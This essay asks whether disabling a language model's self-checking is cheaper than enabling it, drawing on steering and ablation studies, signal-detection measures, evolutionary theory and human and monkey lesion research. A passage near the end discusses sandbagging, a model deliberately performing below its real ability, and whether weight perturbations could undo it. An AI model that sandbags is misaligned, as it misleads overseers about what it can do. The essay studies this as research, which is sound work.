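# Why disabling a model's self-checking may be cheaper than enabling it

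## What self-checking is and what it would mean for disabling it to be cheaper

Self-checking is the process by which a person or machine detects and corrects errors in its own work. A typist does it when they hit the wrong key and reach for backspace before seeing the mistake. Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text a word or part of a word at a time, and they often check themselves in writing. Halfway through a calculation, for example, a model may write "wait, that can't be right" and redo a step. This written self-checking is called reflection. In people, self-checking is part of cognitive control, the broader capacity to monitor behaviour and adjust it to a goal.

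Chang, Lee and Wu (2025) reported in *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* that suppressing a model's reflection is considerably easier than inducing it, and suggested that the same is true of human thought. If this holds in general, it is easier to make a model answer without reflecting than to make it reconsider.

One of their test problems shows the behaviour. John drives away from home for 3 hours at 60 miles an hour, then turns back. Over the next 4 hours, he spends 2 hours at a standstill in traffic, half an hour driving at 30 miles an hour and an hour and a half driving at 80. The task is to find how far he is from home at the end. He drove 180 miles out and 15 + 120 = 135 miles back, so the answer is 45 miles. The researchers gave a model a worked solution with both distances correct but a wrong final answer of 180 miles. When they put "Answer" after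 it, the model answered 180. When they put "Wait" instead, the model subtracted 135 from 180 and answered 45.

Strictly speaking, this is a model checking somebody else's work, since the researchers planted the error. That turns out to matter.

### Four stages and one visible result

To get from the planted error to 45, the model has to detect that something is wrong, act on that instead of carrying on, find the correction, and adopt it as the answer. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) similarly splits the process into detecting, locating and correcting an error. Someone who sees only the final "180" cannot tell which of the four steps failed. The model may have missed the error, noticed it but carried on, or looked for the right answer without finding it.

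Experiments can separate the steps, though. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the false statement that 1 + 1 is 3 in either the user's message or the model's own reply. The model objected and answered 2 when the error was in the user's message, but ended its turn without correcting it when the error was in its own reply. Across 14 models and a range of harder problems, moving the error from the user's message to the model's reply reduced the rate of correct answers by 64.5% on average, even though the models had the knowledge to correct it. The evidence is less clear for mistakes that models made on their own. They caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these when Tsui presented them as someone else's, so for most natural mistakes, the models may simply have lacked the knowledge to correct them. Either way, results on errors planted in a prompt, like the one about John's drive, may not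 apply to a model's own errors.

A model can fail to correct an error even when detection is perfect. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input, to tell right solutions of maths problems from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong solution picked at random, the probe rated the wrong one as more suspect about 95% of the time on one small model, and 72% to 85% of the time on four others. Yet stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions, against 4.87 for right ones. The probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. Yuan and colleagues tested correction more directly by having two models retry exactly the answers that were wrong, which removed the need for detection. Accuracy rose by one percentage point.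 In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), the best follow-up prompt repaired 11.8% of 178 real errors that a probe had flagged. Correction also failed in the example of John's drive, where the model started recalculating when a neutral marker replaced "Wait", but arrived at the wrong answer, 120.

A model can produce a right answer without adopting it as its final one. Yuan and colleagues drew twelve solutions to each problem from the smaller of their two models. At least one was right for 88% of the problems, but the solution that the probe rated safest was right for only 62%. The selection happened outside the model, so these figures illustrate the gap between producing a right answer and adopting it more than they measure it.

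A model does not always need to detect an error before correcting it. In Li's experiments, Claude 3 Haiku flagged 10% of its wrong answers but corrected 29% of them when asked to verify its work, presumably by solving the problem again and reaching a better answer. GPT-3.5 flagged 82% and corrected 27%. Both models are old and the samples are small (148 and 168 errors), but I see no reason to expect detection to be a good proxy for self-checking as a whole in newer models.

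Psychologists make a similar distinction in people. *The neural basis of metacognitive ability* (Fleming and Dolan, 2012) describes an object level, which does the task, and a meta level, which monitors and controls it. Detecting an error is monitoring, and the other three steps are control. People are good at monitoring. *Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) recounts experiments, begun in the 1960s, in which people reliably caught and corrected their own slips without feedback, though less well when the stimulus vanished quickly. People probably notice these mistakes because their brains keep processing evidence after they respond.

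### Sensitivity and criterion

Li measured the 82% only on incorrect solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%. Evaluating a checker also requires knowing how often it flags correct solutions as wrong.

Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence, or a model's error reports, separates right answers from wrong ones. The criterion is how much evidence the person or model needs before reporting an error. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn that researchers often conflate the two, and that simple correlations between confidence and accuracy depend on both. The invented numbers below show how the two can vary separately for a checker that looks at 100 wrong and 100 right answers.

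| Checker | Wrong answers flagged (hits) | Right answers flagged (false alarms) | All flags | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 16 | 66 | about 1 |
| Looser criterion | 84 | 50 | 134 | about 1 |
| Stricter criterion | 16 | 2 | 18 | about 1 |
| Higher sensitivity | 84 | 16 | 100 | about 2 |

The last column is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z turns a rate into a position on a bell curve. Loosening the criterion doubles the number of flags without improving the checker's ability to tell right from wrong. Tightening it hides nearly all self-checking but leaves that ability intact.

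Something like the looser criterion shows up in practice. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, had Llama 3 8B, a small model of that year, answer questions and then reconsider. When the prompt merely repeated the question, the model fixed 29.3% of its wrong answers and kept 90.9% of its right ones, averaged over three tests. A prompt that urged it to look for mistakes raised the first figure to 48.7% and cut the second to 67.8%. Since accuracy afterwards equals

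(accuracy before × share of right answers kept) + (share wrong before × share of wrong answers fixed),

the effect on the maths test is easy to work out. The model started at 71%. Repeating the question took it to 78%, and urging it to find mistakes took it to about 69%, below where it began. People can do better than that: *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence* reports that for three of four subjects, changes of mind corrected errors more often than they spoiled right choices.

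The d′ in the table is only illustrative, because real confidence data violate its assumptions. Fleming and Lau prefer measures such as the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer was given with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is guessing). This area also rises when the task gets easier, so an intervention that makes a model worse at arithmetic can appear to damage its self-checking. To correct for this, Fleming and Lau compare a person's sensitivity with what an ideal self-judge could achieve at the same level of task performance. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends the same for AI systems, but acknowledges that recent work disputes how fully the method separates sensitivity from bias.

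Guessing which quantity an intervention changes is also unsafe. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested the hypothesis that temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, would shift only the criterion. Temperature shifted both the criterion and the measured sensitivity, and accuracy fell.

### Ablation and steering, lesions and enhancers

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer and word position, it holds a long list of numbers, called the activation, which represents its internal state at that point. Each layer takes in the list and adds something to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the list at any depth as the original encoding of the text plus everything the components have added so far. Because the list is a running sum, researchers can add to it or subtract from it themselves.

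In ablation, the researcher sets a component's weights or output to zero, or removes one direction from the activation. A direction is a fixed pattern across all the numbers in the activation, and removing it leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. In steering, the researcher adds a vector to the activation. To compute the vector, the researcher averages the activations over many problems that end in "Wait", averages them again over the same problems ending in "Answer", and subtracts the second average from the first. The difference, v, is the steering vector, and during a later run the activation h becomes h + αv. The number α sets the strength and sign of the push, with positive values pushing towards "Wait" and negative values towards "Answer" (*From Behavior to Mechanism*, 2026). Steering does not change the model's weights (*Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, 2026).

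Two other routes that come up often are elicitation and training. Elicitation brings out an ability that a model already has but seldom shows, usually with a well-chosen prompt. Training changes the model's weights.

The human counterpart of ablation is a lesion, which is lasting damage to a region of the brain. Both show which parts a system needs. Brain scans show only which regions are active during a task, but *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) emphasises that lesions show which regions the task needs. Steering a model towards reflection corresponds to enhancing the brain with drugs, electrical stimulation or practice.

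The pairing is useful but loose. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, zeroed weights in five small models and scored the output for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language that follows some brain injuries. Every symptom they looked for appeared, but not in the same proportions as in the human samples, most of which came from people with aphasia. Repetition loops appeared in 43.4% of the models' outputs and 10.9% of the human samples, while unclear meaning appeared in 14.4% of the outputs and 45.2% of the samples. Zeroing can also push a model into states that never occurred in training, though Roll and colleagues got much the same results when they replaced weights with their averages. In a model seven times larger, however, ablating a single layer produced no detectable symptoms. Barez and colleagues list the hydra effect, in which other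 components make up for the one that a researcher has removed, among the obstacles to control.

Comparing the push needed to disable self-checking with the push needed to enable it is also easier in models than in people. A researcher can push a model by the same amount in opposite directions by flipping the sign of α. In people, "the same push" has no clear meaning, because no drug has a negative dose and no common unit relates the size of a stroke to a milligram of stimulant.

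### Three meanings of "cheaper"

"Cheaper" may mean that a push of a given size does more harm in one direction than good in the other. Steering experiments can test this, but the result depends on headroom, which is how far a score can rise or fall before it reaches its limit. One model in Cacioli's study scored 97.5% on a test with four options per question. It could gain at most 2.5 points, but would have to lose 72.5 to reach the level of guessing. Equal pushes in opposite directions could hardly have changed that score equally, whatever was happening inside the model.

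It may also mean that more of the possible interventions, whether ablating a component or pushing in a direction, impair self-checking than improve it. The comparison depends on which interventions are counted. Roll and colleagues found that lesions in roughly the last third of a model's layers had almost no effect on the language symptoms they measured, so including those layers would make damage look harder to cause.

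"Cheaper" may also mean that disabling takes less money, data or knowledge. John's drive shows no difference on this measure, since "Answer" and "Wait" are one word each. Steering takes more than either because it requires access to a model's activations, which a customer typing into a chat window does not have.

Disabling self-checking can be cheaper in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose only one change in ten thousand improves self-checking, but everybody knows which one it is and making it takes no effort. Someone making changes at random will nearly always do harm, while someone who has read the literature can repair a model as easily as break it. Evidence that disabling is cheaper in one sense is therefore poor evidence that it is cheaper in another.

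Comparing how easily self-checking can be disabled or enabled also requires accounting for side effects. A model that produces gibberish has stopped checking its work, but only because it can no longer do anything coherently. The ablations in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) badly damaged the models' general command of language. To address this problem, the paper proposes varying the amount of damage and comparing different ablations that do equal harm to language overall, in addition to its comparison with random ablations. Attempts at improvement have side effects too. When Yuan and colleagues blended activations from correct solutions in equal parts with those from new attempts at the same problems, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 65% to zero.

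A comparison of disabling and enabling should also account for how long each intervention lasts. Zeroed weights stay at zero until someone restores them, but a steering vector acts only while someone is adding it, and Chang and colleagues added theirs at one layer and one word position. Comparing a permanent ablation that disables self-checking with such a brief push to enable it mixes a difference in duration with the difference in direction.

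## Theory: why damage usually takes less than improvement

There are several general arguments from engineering and evolutionary biology that a complex system is easier to damage than to improve. They apply to a radio or a bacterium as much as to a language model. But each depends on assumptions about the system's structure that self-checking may not meet.

### Stages in series

Suppose self-checking has five stages: looking back at the work at all, then the four from detecting an error to adopting the correction. If each stage works 95% of the time when the one before it worked, the whole process works 0.95⁵ = 77% of the time. Removing any one stage lowers that to zero, a drop of 77 percentage points, while perfecting one raises it by only four points, to 0.95⁴ = 81%.

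The asymmetry between damage and improvement depends on how reliable the stage already is. If the stage works with probability p and the rest of the chain with probability q, the whole chain works with probability pq. Removing the stage lowers that probability by pq, and perfecting it raises it by (1 − p)q, so the loss is p/(1 − p) times the gain. At p = 0.95, the loss is 19 times the gain. At p = 0.5 the two are equal, and below that, perfecting the stage gains more than removing it loses.

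Low values are realistic, because the best follow-up prompt repaired only about 12% of the arithmetic errors that a probe had flagged. A chain with one stage at 12% and four at 95% works about 10% of the time. Removing the weak stage lowers that rate by 10 points, while perfecting it raises the rate by 72. But someone has to find the weak stage and know how to fix it to get that gain, whereas a saboteur can break the chain by removing any of the five stages.

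The series argument also applies less to steering than to ablation. Reducing one stage from 95% to 90% lowers the whole by four points, and raising it to 100% adds the same amount. Steering that moves all five stages by five points can even help more than it hurts, since the whole rises from 77% to 100% when the stages improve and falls to 59% when they worsen. Damage is much larger than improvement only when an intervention can reduce a stage to zero, because a stage at 95% can fall 95 points but rise only five. This is the same headroom problem that affects the final score, applied to a stage of the mechanism.

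Removing a stage is fatal only if nothing bypasses it, too. Claude 3 Haiku, for instance, corrected more errors than it flagged.

### Random changes near an optimum

In 1930, the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher asked how likely a random change is to improve an organism. He compared the organism to a microscope that is nearly in focus. A tiny random turn of the knobs has an almost even chance of sharpening the image, but a large one will almost certainly blur it.

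*Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* (Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues, 2019) sets out the mathematical version. An organism is a point in a space with n dimensions, one for each independent trait. One point is the optimum, and fitness falls as the distance z from it grows. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction, and helps if the organism ends up closer to the optimum.

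Let θ be the angle between the move and the straight line to the optimum. The squared distance after the move is z² − 2zr cos θ + r², so the move helps only if cos θ is greater than r/2z. When there are many dimensions, nearly every direction is almost at right angles to any given line, and cos θ roughly follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1/√n. The chance that a random move helps is therefore about

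1 − Φ(r√n / 2z),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For a move of r = 0.1, the formula gives:

| Dimensions (n) | Chance of helping, starting at z = 1 | Chance of helping, starting at z = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31% | 48% |
| 400 | 16% | 46% |
| 2,500 | 0.6% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 0.00003% | 31% |

The middle column shows why damage is usually expected to be easy. The right-hand column shows how much that expectation depends on starting near the optimum. At ten times the distance and with 2,500 dimensions, a random change is only moderately more likely to hurt than to help. Making the move ten times smaller has the same effect on these odds as starting ten times further away, but small moves also achieve little when they help. According to Nichol and colleagues, the geneticist Motoo Kimura concluded from this that evolution proceeds mostly by changes of intermediate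 size.

Fisher's formula describes random moves, but a steering vector is not random. Suppose performance falls with the square of the distance from the optimum, and a researcher who knows the optimum's direction pushes either straight towards it or straight away from it. Starting at distance z = 1, a push of size r = 0.1 towards the optimum reduces the squared distance by 0.19, and an equal push away increases it by 0.21. With r = 1 the figures are 1 and 3. With r = 2 the push towards the optimum overshoots and gains nothing, while the push away adds 8. So when the push is small, improvement takes little more effort than damage once the direction is known, and most of the effort goes into finding that direction.

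Silander, Tenaillon and Chao (2007) tested whether the starting point matters as much as the model implies. In *Understanding the Evolutionary Fate of Finite Populations*, they bred well-adapted and poorly adapted populations of a virus, whose fitness differed about 300-fold. They estimated that 16% of new mutations were beneficial in the poorly adapted populations and none were in the well-adapted ones. The typical size of a mutation's effect hardly differed between the two.

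Couce, Limdi and colleagues (2024), in *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, ran an experiment closer to ablation. They inserted pieces of DNA into the genes of *E. coli* bacteria, which usually disables the gene, and compared ancestors with descendants that had adapted to the same laboratory conditions. In one lineage, the share of insertions that helped fell from 6.8% in the ancestor to 4.3% after 2,000 generations and 3.2% after 15,000, while the share that harmed stayed at about 20%. Harmful insertions therefore went from about three times as common as helpful ones to about six times as common. Most insertions neither helped nor harmed, which Fisher's formula doesn't allow, because every random move in his model changes the distance to the optimum at least a little.

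The assumption of a single peak may also not matter much. *Global epistasis emerges from a generic model of a complex trait* does not assume one and still predicts that changes become more harmful on average as a population adapts. The bacteria only partly match this prediction, since Couce and colleagues found no consistent trend in the average effect over 50,000 generations.

### Are trained models near an optimum?

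Many random changes to a large model's weights improve it, although Fisher's model would give a change of noticeable size practically no chance of helping if each of the billions of weights counted as a dimension. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added small random numbers to all the weights of models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights and scored the altered copies on reasoning tasks. The smallest models sat on local peaks, as Fisher's model assumes, but many altered copies of the larger ones scored higher than the original. On some tasks most random changes helped, which is impossible in Fisher's model, where the chance of helping approaches one half for tiny changes but never exceeds it.

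The changes that helped most with one task tended to make the model worse at others. Training on many tasks at once had apparently produced a compromise that was close to the best for the average task but not for any particular one. The number of dimensions that matter is probably also far smaller than the number of weights. Gan and Isola cite work in which adjusting just 13 parameters was enough for a model to learn mathematical reasoning tasks.

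Some of the improvement was superficial. Gan and Isola also built a system that tries thousands of random changes, keeps the best 50 copies and lets them vote. On a test of school maths, 19.0% of its answers counted as gains only because the format was now acceptable, and 12.3% because the answer itself was now right. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026, *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*) obtained similar gains without changing the weights. They added a fixed set of random numbers to a model's scores for each possible next word, then selected and voted as before. This raised one model from 63.3% to 81.3% on a harder maths test, compared with 74.7% for random changes to the weights. The voting system's gains are therefore weak evidence that better models lie nearby. The counts of single changes that helped are better evidence because they involved no voting, though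 formatting may explain part of them too.

For self-checking, the compromise between tasks matters most. A model can be near its optimum for language in general and still far from its optimum for catching its own mistakes. Similarly, *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* treats an organism's traits as separate modules, each with its own version of Fisher's model. The share of helpful changes to a module then depends on how well that module already works, regardless of the others. A model that checks itself badly might therefore be easy to improve at self-checking, even if random changes would ruin its grammar.

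### The evolutionary optimality challenge

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg have offered a reason to expect evolved systems to be near an optimum. Their paper *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009) proposed a rule of thumb for judging drugs and other interventions meant to improve healthy people. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (2021), which they wrote with van der Merwe, puts this rule as a question: if the intervention is so beneficial, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" If there is no good answer, they advise looking out for a hidden drawback. For example, genetic engineers gave laboratory mice better memories, but the mice also became more sensitive to pain.

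They accept three kinds of answer:

- **The trade-offs have changed.** The human brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy. When food was scarce, a hungrier brain was a serious liability, but today many people would gladly burn more calories for more mental energy.
- **Evolution could not do it.** No organism can grow a titanium skeleton. Evolution can also get stuck. A smaller appendix is more prone to infection, so natural selection may have been unable to shrink the appendix away gradually, even if having none at all would be better. Or there may have been too little time: only about 35% of adults can digest milk sugar, because the advantage is so recent.
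- **Evolution's goal differs from ours.** Contraception is useful to people precisely because it reduces the number of their descendants.

One simple explanation for why training has not already produced better self-checking in a language model is that the trade-offs have changed. Reflection takes extra words, and therefore time and money. A developer may have trained a model to give short, cheap answers, while a user with a hard problem would happily wait. A drug can change the trade-offs for a virus in a similar way. *Influenza Virus Drug Resistance* estimates that the most helpful mutation gave influenza an advantage of 0.288 with the drug oseltamivir and only 0.117 without it, as one would expect if the drug had moved the optimum away from the virus.

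Like evolution, training cannot reach every improvement, though its limits are different. Training adjusts the weights inside a fixed design, so it cannot attach a calculator or a second model that checks the first. It also ends when the budget runs out, which may be long before the model has stopped improving. Steering changes activations directly, which training never does. Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025), in *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*, note that beneficial mutations run out fastest among the types that a population produces most often. Perhaps steering can likewise reach improvements that training has missed. The analogy is loose, since every change to the weights also alters the activations.

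The difference in goals is probably the best answer for models that have only learned to predict text. People usually correct their mistakes before they publish, so a model can predict published text well without ever stopping to correct itself. Its self-checking can therefore be poor even if that has no hidden benefit. This answer is much weaker for models that developers have also trained at length to get hard problems right, because better self-checking would directly serve that goal. Developers also look for improvements themselves, so if one sentence in the prompt made a model better at everything, they would probably have built the effect in by now.

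The challenge has limits even where it applies. Bostrom and colleagues count improving one subsystem beyond its normal range as enhancement, whether or not the whole person benefits. So an easy way to make a model reflect more often could well exist, and the challenge implies only that it would probably make something else worse, for example by leading the model to abandon right answers. The difficulty of improvement also doesn't show that damage is easy. Both can be difficult, as with the many bacterial genes whose loss hardly matters.

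The bioethicists Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan objected that the argument exaggerates how close evolution comes to an optimum. Bostrom and colleagues reply that they are looking for where evolution falls short, and that overestimating it would only make their rule too cautious. That is a reasonable defence of a rule for deciding whether to try a drug, but it does not support the prediction that damage takes less than improvement, because that prediction requires the system to actually be near its optimum.

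### Redundant checkers

A system may have several mechanisms that do the same job instead of one chain. If three independent checkers each catch 70% of errors, an error escapes only when all three miss it, so together they catch 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3%. If one is removed, the other two still catch 1 − 0.3² = 91%. Disabling the system completely requires removing all three.

Redundancy makes both the loss from damage and the gain from improvement smaller, but it doesn't change the ratio between them. Removing one checker loses 6.3 points and perfecting it gains 2.7, a ratio of 0.7/0.3, the same p/(1 − p) as in the series case.

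A natural example comes from one of the twelve bacterial populations that Couce and colleagues studied, in which two large stretches of DNA, covering about 325 genes, had been copied. Most of the cases in which a gene went from essential to dispensable were in that population, and most of those genes lay in the copied stretches.

The weak point is the assumption that the checkers are independent. Suppose all three rely on one internal error signal, which is present 95% of the time. Together they now catch 92% of errors, and removing one checker still leaves 86%, so an experimenter who ablates checkers one at a time will conclude that the system is robust. But if the shared signal is removed, the checkers catch no errors. Steering may reveal such a weakness where ablating components does not, because a single push on the activation can counteract several components at once if they all write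 the error signal along the same direction.

Extra checkers also raise more false alarms. If each independently flags 10% of right answers and any flag triggers a revision, three checkers together flag 27% of them and two flag 19%. For a model that is usually right and bad at revising, losing a checker could improve accuracy.

### Brakes

Removing part of a model can improve it if that part was suppressing a useful ability, a case the arguments so far leave out. Suppose a model can catch 90% of its errors, but another mechanism suppresses nine out of ten attempts, so it catches only 9%. Destroying the ability would lower that rate by 9 points, while destroying the suppressing mechanism would raise it by 81, so in this case a little damage is enough to enable self-checking.

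The appendix is one example of improvement by removal, and bacterial adaptation has many more. Couce and colleagues report that more than half of the early adaptive mutations probably disabled a gene. Such mutations are common because there are many more ways to break a gene than to refine it. However, some of them removed functions that the bacteria no longer used in the laboratory, which saves resources without releasing any hidden ability.

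A closer parallel is sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability. Gan and Isola discuss a 2025 proposal that training makes some models do this, and that random changes to the weights might restore the lost performance by disrupting whatever suppresses it. They doubt that this explains their results, because random changes also improved a model whose training data and methods are public and show no sign of deliberate sandbagging. But the proposal shows how even random damage could improve performance, if whatever suppresses an ability is easier to disrupt than the ability itself.

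The inhibition argument holds only if the model has an intact ability to check itself, and whatever suppresses that ability can be removed without harming it. Even then, removing the suppression may only lower the model's threshold for revising an answer, so it would fix more errors but also change more correct answers to wrong ones.

### Predictions

The size and even the direction of the difference should therefore depend on how self-checking is organised.

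| Organisation | Expected difference | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Well-tuned stages in series | Large: removing any stage stops self-checking, and improving one barely helps | Self-checking survives the removal of each stage in turn |
| Independent, redundant checkers | Small: removing one costs little | One small removal stops self-checking but leaves other abilities intact |
| A working ability behind a brake | Reversed: removing the brake switches self-checking on | Removals never increase self-checking, or increase only false alarms |

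Real systems can combine these structures. A brake might act on one stage of a chain, and three redundant checkers might feed a single mechanism that decides whether to revise. The same model could then look fragile or robust depending on which part an experimenter disables.

Fisher's model also predicts that pushing towards better self-checking should help up to a point and then do harm as it overshoots, while pushing the other way should do more and more damage until no self-checking is left. An experiment that tries only one strong push in each direction could easily miss the useful range and make improvement look impossible. Random pushes should do worse than aimed ones, and much worse in a well-tuned model.

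The difference between damage and improvement should also grow as self-checking improves. Many small changes should improve self-checking in a model that has only learned to predict text, and fewer should do so after the same model has trained for a long time on hard problems. A proper test would apply the same interventions before and after that training, on problems chosen so that the score starts in the middle of its range both times. If the difference stays the same, distance from an optimum does not cause it.

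## Brain damage, magnetic stimulation and alcohol: how human self-monitoring is impaired

Strokes, tumours and surgery have damaged different parts of the brain in different people. This lets researchers see whether human self-checking works as a chain of stages, which fails if any one stage is damaged, or as a set of redundant checkers, which still works if one is lost.

Fleming and Dolan describe some of the earliest cases of impaired self-monitoring, in people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder that follows chronic alcohol abuse and malnutrition. These patients were worse than other people with amnesia at predicting whether they would recognise an answer they could not recall, although both groups recognised answers equally well. Later studies found a similar weakness in patients with frontal damage but no amnesia. In one study, patients with damage to the lower middle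 part of the right prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead, made poor predictions of this kind but normal confidence judgements. A lesion can therefore impair one kind of self-judgement about memory and spare another.

### Damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex

Poor monitoring was often hard to separate from poor memory in these early studies. Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014), in *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, dealt with this by holding performance steady. They tested seven patients who had lost tissue at the very front of the prefrontal cortex in operations for tumours or epilepsy. The comparison groups were eleven patients with surgical damage to the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, and nineteen healthy people.

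Everyone did two tasks of 200 trials each. In the perception task, two circles filled with dots appeared for 0.7 seconds, and the participant chose the one with more dots. A program adjusted the difference in the number of dots so that everyone got about 65% right. In the memory task, the participant studied a list of 50 words for 30 to 90 seconds, then saw pairs of words and picked the one from the list. After every answer in both tasks, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 6.

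The researchers then computed each person's metacognitive efficiency, the ratio meta-d′/d′, which compares the person with an ideal self-judge, as Fleming and Lau recommend. Here d′ measures how well the person's answers separate the two possibilities, such as more dots on the left or on the right. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal self-judge would need to produce equally informative confidence ratings. An ideal self-judge has a ratio of 1.

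| | Anterior prefrontal damage | Temporal lobe damage | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot judgements correct | 65.9% | 65.6% | 64.6% |
| Average confidence about dots | 3.91 | 3.83 | 4.15 |
| Efficiency for dots | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Efficiency for words | 1.04 | 0.92 | 1.09 |

The patients with anterior prefrontal damage had roughly half the normal efficiency for dots. They were about as confident on average as everyone else, so their criterion had not obviously moved, but their confidence was less closely related to whether they were right. The damage spared the judgement itself. The equal accuracy in the first row is little evidence of this, because the program enforced it, but the patients needed an average difference of only 3.7 dots to reach that accuracy, against 3.5 for healthy people.

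It also spared their monitoring of memory, which suggests that the brain monitors perception and memory at least partly by separate means. But the patients took the tests at least six months after surgery, so their monitoring of memory may have suffered at first and then recovered. Dots may also be harder to monitor than words. Healthy people did worse on them too, and a mild general impairment might appear only in the harder task. Fleming and colleagues consider this unlikely because the two tasks were so similar, but they acknowledge that ruling it out would take patients with impaired monitoring of memory and intact monitoring of perception. The sample was also small, with seven patients who clearly differed from healthy people but whose difference from the temporal lobe group was borderline.

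Here too, healthy people have little room to improve. They scored 0.88 for dots, so a treatment that raised them to the ideal score of 1 would add 0.12, less than a third of the 0.42 gap between them and the patients. Scores can exceed 1, as the healthy group's 1.09 for words shows, but the scale still leaves much more room for harm than for improvement.

### Chosen lesions in monkeys

In animals, researchers can choose which brain area to damage. Kwok, Cai and Buckley (2019), in *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, studied three macaques with lesions in the upper outer part of the prefrontal cortex, three with lesions in the orbitofrontal cortex (above the eyes), and seven with no lesions. Each monkey touched a red cross on a screen, then a blue square, and then had to choose between two red crosses, one of which was in the original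 position. One version of the task varied the delay before the choice from 1 to 16 seconds, and the other varied the distance between the two crosses.

Neither lesion impaired the monkeys' memory for positions. To measure monitoring, Kwok and colleagues counted a monkey as confident when it responded faster than its own median time. Fast responses are normally more accurate than slow ones. In the monkeys with upper prefrontal lesions, this difference disappeared in the version of the task that varied the distance between the crosses, but not in the version that varied the delay. The monkeys with orbitofrontal lesions monitored normally in both versions, although their lesions had severely impaired them on a test of switching between rules.

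The finding resembles the human one, since damage to one prefrontal area impaired monitoring of one kind of task but not performance on the task itself. But it is fragile, because a direct test of whether the lesion affected one version more than the other did not reach significance. When the distance varied, monitoring was weak even in the healthy monkeys, and only two of the six that completed this version had individual monitoring scores clearly above those from random pairings of speed and accuracy.

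Response time may also be a poor substitute for confidence. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* (Cai, Jin and colleagues, 2022), which Kwok also co-authored, measured confidence more directly. After each choice, a monkey had to keep its hand on the screen for an unpredictable time to earn a possible reward, so a longer wait indicated more confidence. Under normal conditions, the monkeys' waiting times had no detectable relation to their response times.

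### Is the anterior cingulate cortex necessary?

The anterior cingulate cortex lies where the two halves of the brain face each other. According to an influential theory, it detects conflict between competing responses and prompts other regions to exert more control. Much of the evidence for this theory comes from brain scans taken during the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, such as "yellow" printed in red. The region is active during these trials, but people may be able to complete them without it.

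In 2005, the neuroscientists Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested people with damage to the anterior cingulate. *Dissociable Processes of Cognitive Control during Error and Non-Error Conflicts* recounts that these patients adjusted normally to changes in conflict, both in the Stroop task and in one that required them to withhold a response on some trials. *Distinct Roles for the Anterior Cingulate and Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortices* (Boschin, Brkic and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar result from six patients who did a card-sorting task. Damage to the anterior cingulate left adjustment to conflict intact, while damage to the outer prefrontal cortex abolished it.

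The largest test, *Cognitive control & the anterior cingulate cortex* (Cipolotti, Mole and colleagues, 2024), analysed Stroop performance in 176 patients with brain injuries. Scores depended on the left outer frontal region and not on the anterior cingulate, and adding information about cingulate damage made the statistical model worse. Too few cingulate lesions could have produced the same result, but the method did link damage in this area to poor performance on a different test, in which people list words that start with a given letter.

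Earlier results conflict. Cipolotti and colleagues cite a study of 63 patients that did link Stroop performance to the anterior cingulate. They also cite a study of 15 people who had undergone cingulotomy, an operation that destroys part of the region on both sides. Larger lesions were associated with worse scores. Another team reported in 2012 that cingulotomy abolished people's adjustment to difficult trials. But van Steenbergen, Haasnoot and colleagues (2015), in *Practice explains abolished behavioural adaptation after human dorsal anterior cingulate cortex lesions*, tested people before and after a dummy treatment and concluded that the loss might be due to practice, which patients also get by taking the same test before and after surgery.

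The Stroop task measures cognitive control in general. The most informative study of error detection itself is *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling* (Maier, Di Gregorio and colleagues, 2015). Within about a tenth of a second of a mistake, scalp electrodes normally pick up a negative voltage called the error-related negativity. Maier and colleagues recorded it in seven men with damage to the front part of the anterior cingulate and adjacent tissue, seven with damage outside the frontal lobes, and seven healthy men. The men indicated which way an arrow pointed while ignoring distracting arrows, then judged their own response by saying "correct" or "wrong" in Italian.

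In healthy men the voltage after errors was 9.6 microvolts more negative than after correct responses, but in men with cingulate damage the difference was only 1.8. Yet the men with cingulate damage reported their errors about as well as the others did. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, they and the other patients both scored 97.7, and healthy men scored 99.0. A later brain signal, which researchers associate with conscious awareness of an error, was also similar in all three groups.

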